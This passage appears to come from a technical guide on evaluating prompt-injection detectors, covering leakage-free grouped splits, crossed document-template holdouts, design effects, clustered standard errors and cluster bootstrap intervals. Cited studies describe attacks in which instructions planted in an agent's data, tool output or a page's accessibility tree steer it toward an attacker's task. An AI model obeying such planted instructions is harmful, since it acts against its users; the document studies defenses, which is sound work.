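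Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, use this method on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. Their preprint is a vendor's report on its own detector. They link chunks of the same long prompt, link near-duplicates found with MinHash at a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8, and use union-find to merge all linked rows into groups. Their main score comes from a random split by row. The grouped split is a diagnostic, and they treat the difference in F1 (a combination of precision and detection rate) between the two splits as an estimate of leakage.

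Goehausen and Sousa state that this diagnostic is worthless if no row is a chunk of a longer prompt and there are no near-duplicates. Every row is then its own component, so the grouped folds are just random folds and the difference in F1 doesn't measure leakage. Their data come close to that case. Every prompt fitted into a single chunk, so the chunk key linked no rows and the diagnostic depends entirely on the near-duplicate search, which misses paraphrases and prompts that share only a template.

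### Components that swallow the dataset

If the team with 20 reused templates links rows by both document and template, union-find will almost certainly put all 2,000 rows in one component, leaving no separate groups to split. Each document's injected prompts link it to several templates, and each template links it to dozens of other documents, so a chain connects nearly any two rows.

Near-duplicate links can chain in the same way. Two rows with a similarity of 0.8 have a Jaccard distance of 0.2, and these distances can add up along a chain, so rows five links apart may share no shingles. A likely cause is shared boilerplate, such as a long system prompt at the start of every prompt. It helps to check the size of the largest component before splitting. If it is too large, the team can strip the boilerplate before computing shingles, raise the threshold, or delete the few rows that bridge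 two large components. If the links come from templates, these fixes won't help much, and the team should treat documents and templates as two separate groupings.

### Documents crossed with templates

To test on documents and templates that are both new, the team holds out 40 documents and 4 templates. If the templates are spread evenly, the 1,000 injected prompts fall into four blocks:

| | 16 training templates | 4 held-out templates |
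|---|---|---|
| 160 training documents | 640 rows | 160 rows |
| 40 held-out documents | 160 rows | 40 rows |

The detector trains on the 640 rows, and only the 40 rows in the opposite corner have both a new document and a new template. The 320 mixed rows can't go into training, because each shares a document or a template with the test rows. They can't count towards the main test result either. Holding out a fifth of each source therefore excludes about a third of the injected prompts from both training and the main test, and leaves only 4% for testing. Rotating through five groups of documents and five groups of templates would test every injected prompt once, but would require training 25 detectors.

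The mixed rows can still be used as separate tests. If a detector catches 95% of attacks that use known templates in new documents but 60% of attacks that use new templates in known documents, it generalizes poorly to unfamiliar attacks, and training it on more documents would not help much.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built a crossed test of this kind using AgentDojo, a simulated environment. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out a user's task, such as paying a bill, while an attacker plants instructions for a different task in the agent's data. Every attack pairs a user task with an attacker task. They trained on half of the user tasks combined with half of the attacker tasks, which is a quarter of the possible pairs, and drew their test attacks from the other three quarters.

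The negative examples included each attack's clean twin, which is the same point in a run of the same user task without the injection. The twin depends only on the user task, so an attack in a test quarter could still share its twin with a training attack. Kale and Vishwanath dropped those test attacks, so almost all the remaining ones have user tasks that don't appear in training, though some of their attacker tasks do.

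Even in the quarter where both tasks were new, the test prompts were still related to the training prompts, because AgentDojo reuses one attacker account, such as a bank account number, throughout an application. A probe may therefore be partly detecting that string. To remove this overlap, Kale and Vishwanath also trained on each of the six possible pairs of the four applications and tested on the other two, which shared no tools, data, tasks or accounts with the training pair. The median AUROC of their improved probe for separating attacks from their clean twins was 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.92 in new ones. At the default threshold, it flagged 96% of attacks written as plain text in familiar applications and 58% in new ones. Since everything about the application changed at once, the drop cannot be attributed to the accounts alone.

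### Attacks and clean prompts from different sources

Suppose the team had taken its attacks from a hacking forum and its clean prompts from office email. Even after a split by document, the attacks would be in forum style and the clean prompts in email style, in both training and test. Fomin's single-class datasets have this problem. Holding the forum data out of training exposes it, but the held-out set then contains only attacks, so it can be used to measure the detection rate but not the FPR.

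It is better to build both classes from one pool of documents, so that source style doesn't predict the label. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a test set in which each attack is a payload inserted into the middle of a benign document, and each clean row is an untouched document from a separate part of the same pool. Although no document appears in both classes, all rows built from the same document must still go in the same split.

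Splitting the base documents and seed attacks before writing variants makes grouping easier, because each variant stays in its parent's split. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) generated adapted versions of failed attacks only from parents in the training split.

### Tuning and thresholds inside the training clusters

Related rows can also leak between the training and validation data, even when the test set is split by group. Developers usually set aside part of the training data to choose settings, decide when to stop training and fix the threshold. If they pick these validation rows at random, the rows will have siblings in the rest of the training data. Validation scores then keep improving while the detector memorises documents, so training stops too late and the threshold is set too low. The grouped test set will still measure the detector's performance accurately, but the detector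 will be worse than it could have been.

Goehausen and Sousa set aside 15% of each training fold for early stopping and for choosing a threshold. They balance this inner split by label, including in the diagnostic with grouped folds, so near-duplicates may fall on both sides of the split. Their preprint also gives two incompatible accounts of how they chose the headline threshold, one in which they searched over predictions on the held-out folds and one in which they used the inner validation data. If the first account is correct, they computed the reported FPR on the same rows they used to set the threshold.

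The layer that a probe reads is another such setting. Fomin's comparison of four language models selects each model's layer by its accuracy under LODO, so the held-out datasets influenced the choice, and the true gap may be somewhat larger than reported. Kale and Vishwanath instead used a fifth of their training tasks to choose the layer, which kept the test data out of the choice. Almost every layer scored near 1.0 on familiar applications, so they picked a layer near the middle of the model by rule, and found that it was not the best layer for every model. Their validation data contained no new applications, so they could not use it to tell which layer would work in those.

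For a claim about new datasets, the validation data should therefore also come from datasets that the detector has not trained on. Nested grouped cross-validation does this by holding out clusters for testing in each outer round and further clusters for comparing settings in the inner rounds. By Baygin and colleagues' formula, five outer folds, five inner folds and ten candidate settings require 5 × (5 × 10 + 1) = 255 training runs, which take little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a fine-tuned network.

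The team should also compute the means and standard deviations for feature scaling from the training rows only and apply them unchanged to the test rows. Leakage is a greater danger for any feature that uses labels. In *bioLeak*, a paper on software for detecting leakage in biomedical data, Korkmaz (2026) simulated 40 subjects with three measurements each and kept each subject's measurements together in one fold. The AUROC was 0.54, but it rose to 0.92 when Korkmaz added each subject's own share of positive outcomes as a feature, with the folds unchanged. A feature such as "share of this document's prompts that were attacks" would inflate a detector's AUROC in the same way.

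### Checks on a finished split

The basic check is that no source key or component appears on both sides of the split. This check is worthless if different sources share a key, as in Kirin's mathematics items. Adding the dataset and subject to the key prevents these collisions, and the team can also confirm that each key maps to exactly one source text.

Searching for the most similar pairs across the boundary can find related prompts that the keys missed. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) measured word-level overlap with the detectors' training data and found two matches above 0.95, both benign prompts that were similar but not identical.

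Documents also have to stay in the same fold when the data changes. If a program shuffles documents with a fixed seed and someone later adds ten documents, the shuffle changes, and documents that trained last month's detector can end up in this month's test set. A stable hash avoids this. The team computes a fixed function such as SHA-256 of each source key, divides the result by five and uses the remainder as the fold, so a document's fold never depends on the others. Python's built-in hash is unsuitable for text because by default its values change from run to run. Hashing doesn't balance the labels, and a new row can still connect a training component to a test component, in which case the team should leave that row out. Shire and Kim used a simpler method, publishing their split files with checksums so that others can verify they have the same split.

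A permutation test shows whether a detector can exploit a particular relation between training and test prompts. The team flips a coin for each document, gives all ten of its rows the resulting label, and trains and tests the detector on these meaningless labels. If the split keeps each document's rows together, the AUROC should scatter around 0.5 over repeated flips. Under a random split of the rows, a detector that can recognise documents will score well above 0.5. The team can test for shared templates in the same way by flipping a coin for each template. The test only covers relations the team can identify. If the team doesn't recognise that two documents are copies, it will flip a separate coin for each, and the test will miss their similarity.

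Goehausen and Sousa's random-label control is weaker. They shuffled the labels, compared them with the detector's existing predictions without retraining, and took the chance-level result as confirmation that there was no leakage through row identity. But existing predictions would score at chance against shuffled labels however badly the split leaked. Retraining on labels shuffled row by row would not reveal group leakage either, because siblings would then have unrelated labels.

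Software that tests whether folds and sources are associated will raise a false alarm under LODO. It will report a perfect association, which Korkmaz notes is expected when a researcher deliberately holds out whole studies.

### Is a grouped split too pessimistic?

Some deployed detectors, like the help desk's, mostly screen documents that were in their training data, so a test that uses only new documents may underrate them. Medical researchers debated a similar point in 2017. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) examined algorithms that diagnose patients from phone and wearable sensors. It compared record-wise validation, which splits individual recordings at random, with subject-wise validation, which keeps each person's recordings together.

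Their argument starts from an imaginary study of four people, two healthy and two with Parkinson's disease, whose walking speeds are a poor indicator of the disease. Subject-wise validation gives an accuracy of about 50%, while record-wise validation gives 100% because each person's speed identifies them.

In real data from 30 people performing six activities, record-wise validation gave an error of about 2%, regardless of how many people were included. The subject-wise error was 27% with two people and 7 to 9% with 30. Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients so that they could measure the true error on new people, and the subject-wise estimate was closer to it. Of the 62 published studies they reviewed, 28 used record-wise validation.

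Max Little, who had reviewed the paper, disagreed in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). He proposed a model in which each recording is an independent draw from a mixture of people. In this model, recordings of one person are alike, but a random split still gives training and test sets with the same distribution. Holding out a person removes part of the mixture from training, so the algorithm underfits and the error estimate is too high. As evidence, he presented a dataset in which successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated. He added that the real fault is confounding in the data. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, an algorithm can learn to detect age instead of disease, and subject-wise validation will not reveal this.

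Saeb and colleagues replied that record-wise validation on a small sample would let them diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose.

Little's model is correct for a clinic whose future recordings come from the people already in the study, but it fails for a new patient, who adds a new component to the mixture. The low correlation he reports doesn't change this. It shows that recordings vary independently around each person's own average, but the study has still sampled only one average per person. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, put the distinction formally. For a claim about new people, the expected error must average over people, so all of a person's recordings belong on the same side of the split. The expected error for a known patient's prognosis is conditional on that person, whose recordings should appear in both the training and test sets.

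As Little argues, a grouped split cannot remove a confound. Li and colleagues' experiment with gibberish banners showed this for detectors. He is also right that a grouped split can underestimate how well the final detector will perform, because that detector will train on all the sources. Saeb and colleagues' own subject-wise error fell as the number of people grew. Using more folds reduces this bias because each detector then trains on more sources, but Varoquaux warns against testing on one person at a time, since very small test sets give unreliable estimates. Little's suggestion to run both kinds of validation and investigate any large difference is easy to follow and suits detectors well.

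If a deployment mixes known and new documents, the team can measure detection on both and weight the results. Suppose that at a fixed threshold the detector catches 95% of injections in known documents and 80% in new ones, and that 70% of attacks arrive in known documents. The expected detection rate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5%, whereas a random split would give only about 95%. Even that figure needs some care, because Saeb and colleagues point out that a random split of a known patient's records uses later records to predict earlier ones. For known documents, the test prompts should therefore be later than the training prompts.

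## Why related test prompts carry less information

A grouped split keeps prompts related to the test prompts out of the training data, but the team's 200 injected test prompts still come from only 40 documents, five from each. A document in which instructions are hard to spot may cause five misses, just as the security manual caused five false alarms. Another sample of 40 documents might contain no such document, or three. The uncertainty in the measured detection rate therefore depends on the number of documents as well as the number of prompts.

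### Intraclass correlation

Suppose the team could write endless injected prompts for each document. Each document would then have its own detection rate, and these rates would differ. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between clusters, as *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it:

ρ = σ²(between) / ( σ²(between) + σ²(within) )

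It is 0 if every document has the same detection rate, and 1 if the detector catches either all or none of each document's injections.

A detector with a detection rate of 0.90 misses a randomly chosen injection 10% of the time. If its results on injections in the same document have a correlation of 0.3, then once it has missed one, the chance that it misses another in that document is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 37%.

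### The design effect

Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome, and suppose there are k clusters of m rows each, so that n = km. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each cluster has m rows with variance σ² and m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different rows with covariance ρσ², so the variance of a cluster's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The clusters are independent, so the variance of the grand total is k times this. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

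(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the rows were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/n. Survey researchers call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated rows that would give the same precision.

In the running example, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the average, rises from 0.021 to 0.031. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so it grows from 4.2 to 6.2 percentage points.

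More variants of the same documents barely help:

| Test documents | Injected prompts per document | Prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 91 | 0.031 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.7 | 108 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 30.7 | 130 | 0.026 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 2.2 | 182 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 0.021 |

As m grows, the variance approaches ρσ²/k, so with 40 documents the standard error cannot fall below 0.026. The effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, or 133, however many prompts the team writes for those documents. Adding 40 documents with five injected prompts each would reduce the standard error more than adding any number of prompts for the existing documents.

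However, new documents may cost more than new variants. If finding a document costs r times as much as writing one prompt, the most precise test for a given budget has about √( r(1 − ρ)/ρ ) prompts per document. For r = 10 and ρ = 0.3, that is 4.8 prompts, so the team's choice of five was sensible. If ρ were 0.7, the best number would be about two.

The 6.2-point margin gives an interval from 83.8% to 96.2%. Symmetric intervals like this one become unreliable for rates near 100%, where many detectors operate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses the effective sample size in formulas designed for such rates, after reducing it slightly further to account for the limited number of clusters. One of these formulas, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 81.8% to 94.7% here. This method is still an approximation, and *What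 AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own rate.

### Miller's clustered standard error

The team does not need to estimate ρ to get a standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that works directly on the scores:

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is the score of row i, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and s̄ is the average score. SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, which treats all n rows as independent. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different rows from the same cluster. A pair adds a positive amount if both scores lie on the same side of the average and a negative amount if they lie on opposite sides. If rows in a cluster are unrelated, these amounts tend to cancel and SE is close to SE₀. If the rows in each cluster are identical, each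 cluster counts as a single observation.

Suppose the detector misses 20 of the 200 injected prompts. It misses none in 30 documents, one each in five documents and three each in the last five. With an average of 0.9, a pair of hits adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a hit and a miss add −0.09, and two misses add 0.81. A document has 20 ordered pairs, which gives the following sums:

| Misses in the document | Documents | Sum per document | Total |
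|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 19 |

Dividing the grand total of 22 by 200² gives 0.00055. Adding SE₀² (0.00045) gives 0.001, so SE = √0.001 = 0.032, which matches the design effect calculation. Nearly all of the increase comes from the five documents with three misses each.

### Clusters of different sizes

Miller's formula needs no change when cluster sizes differ, but in the design effect m has to be the size-weighted mean Σm²/Σm instead of the plain average, because large clusters contribute more pairs. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, writes this weighted mean as the plain average times 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. If 20 of the team's documents had one injected prompt each and the other 20 had nine, the average would still be five, but the weighted mean would be 8.2. The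 design effect would rise to 3.2 and the margin to 7.4 points.

The plain average cluster size is close to the weighted mean when sizes vary little, and Anglin, following the survey statistician Leslie Kish, calls it a reasonable approximation. But in a collection of news articles that Noonan analysed, the average was 15 sentences per article and the weighted mean was 26. Sizes can differ even if every document has ten prompts, because precision is computed only over flagged rows, and the number of flagged rows varies between documents.

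The correction can fail if group size is related to the outcome. In a dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores. Noonan found that the formula predicted a 5.6-fold increase in the standard deviation, while resampling whole questions gave a 4.5-fold increase. In such data the team must also decide whether to average over prompts or over documents. If long documents yield more prompts and are harder for the detector, the average over prompts will be lower.

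### One dataset, several effective sample sizes

A dataset has no single effective sample size, because the correlation within clusters depends on the metric and the threshold. For a detection rate or an FPR, it depends on whether two rows from one cluster tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. Noonan sampled whole news articles, about 1,000 sentences at a time. For estimating the share of scores below a cutoff, such a sample carried as much information as 217 independent sentences when the cutoff was at the median and 621 when it was at the 95th percentile.

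The correlation between raw scores is a poor substitute for the correlation in whether scores pass a threshold. On a reading-comprehension dataset, Noonan estimated that the correlation within paragraphs was about zero (−0.003) for raw scores but 0.064 for whether a score passed the 90th percentile.

The team should also compute the correlation separately for injected and clean prompts. If all rows in a cluster have the same label, as in Jeon and colleagues' hold-out set, a good detector flags nearly everything in some clusters and nearly nothing in others. Pooling the two classes would produce a very high correlation simply because the detector works. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives this reason for a related case, in which a language model judges each item repeatedly.

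### Measured design effects

In 2024, Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three popular language model evaluations. The ratio of clustered to ordinary error was largest on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where it was 3.05. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

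Later studies have found both larger and smaller effects. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions made from each rule. Models got nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all wrong, and accounting for this widened the 95% margin from 1.2 to 7.5 points. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, had 2,400 rows that carried as much information as 407 independent ones. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that accounting for repeated prompts made practically no difference on data from Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, because few prompts occur more than once.

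| Test | Cluster | Rows per cluster | Correlation | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (Miller) | passage | 16 | not given | 3.05 |
| MGSM, mathematics in ten languages (Miller) | question | 10 | not given | 1.88 |
| RACE-H, reading (Miller) | passage | 3.3 | not given | 1.10 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | rule | 45 | 0.90 | 6.3 |
| *Who Gets Named* | prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| Arena (*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*) | prompt | about 1 | not given | 1.00 |

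Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect by drawing test sets repeatedly from a larger pool. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only about half the time. Multiplying the width of these intervals by the square root of the design effect, with a correlation estimated from other questions, raised this to between 93% and 98% for tests with clustered problems.

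With a correlation of 0.74, the formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation for ten templates, but Qiu measured a 3.5-fold one on held-out questions. The draws from 100 templates used up much of a limited pool, so they overlapped and varied less than the formula assumes. Correcting for this brought the prediction within 1% of the measurement.

None of these studies measured a detector, so the team can't take its correlation from them. The correlation was 0.74 among variants of one template but only about 0.03 among programming tasks from the same code repository. Five rewordings of one injection are probably more like the template variants than five different attacks in one document are, so their correlation may be higher. The team could estimate the correlation in advance by cross-validating the detector on its 160 training documents, with each document kept in one fold.

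### When clustering narrows the interval

Relatedness can also make an estimate more precise. Suppose some documents, such as the security manual, raise the detector's scores on all their prompts. The detector then catches more of their injections but also flags more of their clean prompts, so within such a document, correct answers on injected prompts tend to go with wrong answers on clean ones.

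Suppose a team tests a weak detector on 40 documents of two kinds, 20 of each. In the high-scoring documents, it catches 95% of injections and flags 55% of clean prompts. In the low-scoring ones, it catches 45% and flags 5%. The overall detection rate is 70%, and accounting for clustering widens its margin of error from 6.4 to 9.4 points because the two kinds differ so much. But expected accuracy over a document's ten prompts is 70% for both kinds. Which documents the team draws therefore hardly affects accuracy, and accounting for clustering shrinks the margin of error for accuracy from 4.5 to 3.8 points.

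For this design, with equal variances in the two classes, the design effect for accuracy is 1 + 4a − 5b, where a is the correlation between two prompts of the same class and −b is the correlation between an injected and a clean prompt. The coefficients are 4 and 5 because each row has four siblings of its own class and five of the other. In the example, a and b are both about 0.3, so the design effect is about 0.7.

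A good detector benefits much less from errors offsetting one another, because it makes few errors. If it is right on 90% of each class, b cannot exceed 0.11. With a = 0.3, the design effect for accuracy is then at least 1.6, so clustering widens the accuracy interval too.

The design effect can vary widely between outcomes in the same survey. In a survey of health centres in Mali, *Prevention of Malaria in Pregnancy with Intermittent Preventive Treatment* reports a design effect of 0.58 for whether staff told women to return in four to five weeks, from a correlation of −0.007, and 21 for whether women took their medicine under observation. A correlation that close to zero may be due to chance, but if the team's formula gives a narrower interval for accuracy, that isn't evidence of a mistake in the code.

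### Comparing two detectors on the same prompts

The same cancellation helps when the team compares two detectors. A document that is hard for both lowers both detection rates and has little effect on the difference between them. The team should therefore compute each row's score difference and apply the clustered formula to those differences. Miller recommends this for comparing language models that answer the same questions.

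Suppose detector A has the 20 misses described above, and detector B misses the same 20 prompts plus ten more, each in a different document where A missed nothing. The detection rates are 90% for A and 85% for B. If the team combines the two clustered standard errors as though the detectors had run on separate test sets, the 5-point difference has a margin of 8.6 points, which is inconclusive. If the team instead calculates the difference on each prompt, only ten differences are nonzero and their clustered margin is 2.7 points, so on this evidence A is better.

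Real detectors' misses overlap less neatly. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading language models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

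Pairing removes only what the detectors have in common. If one does better on legal contracts and the other on emails, the differences between them will still be similar for prompts from the same document, so the clustered formula is still necessary. Kotawala compared adjacently ranked models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions. Four of the nine comparisons had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the observed size when the questions were treated as independent, and six did when the 14 subjects were treated as clusters.

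It would be a mistake to multiply the standard error of a paired difference by the square root of one detector's design effect. *Who Gets Named* corrects comparisons between groups of prompts with a design effect computed within each group, but leaves comparisons between models uncorrected because every model received the same prompts.

### Documents within suppliers

Documents can also come in groups. Suppose the 40 test documents come from eight suppliers, five from each. The team could cluster by document or by supplier, and the choice can change the margin a great deal. If the five documents with three misses each all come from one supplier, and the five with one miss each come from five other suppliers, clustering by supplier raises the margin from 6.2 to 13.1 points.

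In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain the effect of each mistake. Clustering too finely leaves out real correlations, so intervals are too narrow, and more rows from the same clusters make the error worse. Clustering too coarsely means estimating correlations that are really zero, which adds noise, especially when there are few coarse clusters. With only eight suppliers, if the five bad documents came from five different ones, the supplier-level margin could come out at only 2.0 points, which is far below the document-level margin and not credible.

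Even a slight resemblance between documents from one supplier can substantially increase the standard error, because a coarse cluster contains so many pairs of documents. According to calculations in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the standard error by 1.04 in clusters of ten, 1.41 in clusters of 100 and 3.31 in clusters of 1,000.

As a rule of thumb, economists often cluster either at the coarsest feasible level or at the level that gives the largest standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues consider the second rule safer when there are few coarse clusters, although it can make intervals needlessly wide. Another approach is to choose the level based on how the data were produced. Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomization, and *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Abadie and colleagues in which sampling and assignment determine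 the level, rather than correlation alone. If the detector will only ever serve the eight suppliers, new data will contain new documents but no new suppliers, so clustering by document is enough. If the eight are a sample of the suppliers it will serve, the team should cluster by supplier and also hold out whole suppliers when it splits the data.

A grouping can explain a lot of variance without being a cluster in this sense. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty. The design effect predicted the extra spread fairly well when each draw took a random selection of these groups, but ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix. Likewise, attack type is not a cluster for the team if every version of its test set would contain the same share of each type.

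MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, propose a test for choosing between a fine and a coarse level of clustering, such as document and supplier. To apply it to a detection rate, the team subtracts the average from every score and adds up the results within each document. The fine variance is the sum of the squares of these document totals. For the coarse variance, the team adds the document totals within each supplier before squaring. Apart from small-sample corrections, the two variances differ by the sum of the products of totals from different documents of the same supplier. These products should average out to about zero if the documents are unrelated. The test divides the difference by an estimate of its standard error, and a large positive value is evidence for clustering by supplier.

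A small value is much weaker evidence for clustering by document, because with eight suppliers the test could easily miss a real correlation. MacKinnon and colleagues also warn that choosing the level by such a test itself produces false positives, because the researcher uses the narrower interval whenever the test misses real coarse clustering. If all the documents came from one supplier, the test provides no information about suppliers in general.

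## The cluster bootstrap for detector metrics

Miller's formula gives the standard error of an average over rows. The detection rate and the FPR at a fixed threshold are such averages, but most other detector metrics are not. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of detected attacks, false alarms and missed attacks, so both the numerator and the denominator vary from one test set to another. AUROC averages over pairs of rows, and each row belongs to many pairs. The detection rate at 1% FPR depends on a threshold computed from the clean prompts' scores.

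A few prompts can determine this last metric. With the team's 200 clean test prompts, an FPR of 1% allows two false positives, so the third-highest clean score sets the threshold. If the security manual's five clean prompts have the five highest scores, that one document sets the threshold for every attack. The team can estimate this effect by building new test sets from its existing clusters and recomputing the metric on each.

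### Drawing whole documents

For a test set with k clusters, the cluster bootstrap works as follows:

1. Score every test row once with the trained detector. The scores stay the same from here on.
2. Draw k clusters at random with replacement. Some clusters will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Put all rows of each drawn cluster into the new test set. The rows of a cluster drawn twice count twice.
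4. Compute the metric on the new test set in exactly the same way as on the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

Economists call this the pairs cluster bootstrap. MacKinnon and colleagues note that it suits a wide variety of models. They usually prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, but it applies only to regression models, so it can't be used for an AUROC.

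Step 3 is easy to get wrong in code. A program that selects all rows whose document is in the list of drawn documents includes each document only once, however often it was drawn. For a simple average over many documents, this error makes the interval about a quarter too narrow. Repeated draws also need separate identifiers if the metric groups rows by document, because the program would otherwise merge the copies.

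A test with five documents is small enough to work through by hand. Each document has four attacks:

| Document | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 |
| B | 4 of 4 |
| C | 4 of 4 |
| D | 0 of 4 |
| E | 3 of 4 |

The detection rate is 15/20, or 0.75. A row bootstrap treats the 20 attacks as unrelated, so its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 0.097.

The cluster bootstrap draws five documents with replacement. If it draws A, D, D, B and E, the new test set has 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 3 = 11 detections, a rate of 0.55. The standard error depends on how far the document rates (1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.75) lie from their average of 0.75. The squared deviations are 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.5625 and 0, which average 0.15. Dividing by the number of documents, five, gives a variance of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.173. Miller's formula gives the same result because the detection rate is a simple average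 over clusters of equal size.

Five documents give only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, so we can compute the percentiles exactly. The cluster interval runs from 0.35 to 1.00 and the row interval from 0.55 to 0.90. Most of the difference comes from document D. About 33% of draws leave it out and have a detection rate of at least 0.75. Another 26% include it two or more times and have a rate of at most 0.60. Even the wider interval is untrustworthy, because bootstrap intervals from so few clusters tend to be too narrow.

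### When to re-choose the threshold

If the team fixed its threshold on validation data before looking at the test data, the threshold is part of the detector and must stay the same in every resample. The interval then describes the detection rate or FPR of the detector as shipped. If the team instead sets the threshold from the test data, as it does for the detection rate at 1% FPR, it must choose a new threshold in every resample.

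In the example with the security manual, about 36% of resamples leave the manual out, and the threshold then drops to the level of the other clean prompts. Suppose the detector catches 70% of attacks at 1% FPR with the manual in the test set and 90% without it. If the team re-chooses the threshold in each resample, the interval will cover both figures. If the team kept the original threshold, the interval would lie around 70%, and the FPR would differ from 1% in most resamples.

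Li and colleagues re-choose the threshold when they report the FPR at a detection rate of 95%. Besides the banners on screenshots, they tested instructions hidden in tool output and in the accessibility tree, a text description of a web page's elements that the agent reads. For the accessibility tree, the FPR at 95% detection was 0.748, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.835. The interval extends 0.22 below the estimate but only 0.09 above it, which a single standard error could not show.

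The test set has 20 attacks of each kind, so a detector can miss one and still reach 95% detection. In about 26% of resamples, the lowest-scoring attack appears at least twice, and its score then affects the threshold. One unusual attack trajectory can therefore change the false positive rate substantially.

If a team wants to know how well its whole procedure works, including the choice of threshold on validation data, it can also resample the validation documents, choose a threshold on each resample, and apply it to a resample of the test documents. How much this widens the interval depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. Shire and Kim trained their best neural classifier five times, and the best validation threshold ranged from 0.010 to 0.904, but the F1 on test data hardly changed (standard deviation 0.0008). In one of these runs, about 95% of the scores for harmless prompts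 that resemble attacks were either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, so most thresholds in between would give nearly the same decisions.

### AUROC and the covariance between classes

In the team's test set, each document supplies both attacks and clean prompts, so the two groups that AUROC compares are not independent. Working out each document's contribution shows how this affects the standard error.

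For each attack, take the share of clean prompts that it outscores and subtract the AUROC. Adding up the results for all attacks in document c gives A_c. For each clean prompt, take the share of attacks that outscore it, subtract the AUROC and add up the results in the same way to get B_c. With P attacks and N clean prompts in total, and ignoring small-sample corrections, the variance is approximately

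Σ (A_c/P + B_c/N)² = ΣA_c²/P² + ΣB_c²/N² + 2·ΣA_cB_c/(PN)

The first two terms grow when attacks in one document resemble one another, or when its clean prompts do. This is the usual design effect. The third term, the covariance between the classes, can be positive or negative. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered ROC Curve Data* (Obuchowski, 1997) gives an estimator of this form.

Suppose four attacks score 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40, and four clean prompts score 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. The attack has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. Now suppose the eight prompts come from four documents, with one attack and one clean prompt from each. The AUROC is the same whichever attack shares a document with which clean prompt, but the standard error is not:

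| Arrangement | Standard error, formula | Standard error, all possible resamples |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring attacks share documents with high-scoring clean prompts | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| Attacks and clean prompts are unrelated | 0.147 | 0.160 |
| High-scoring attacks share documents with low-scoring clean prompts | 0.207 | 0.219 |

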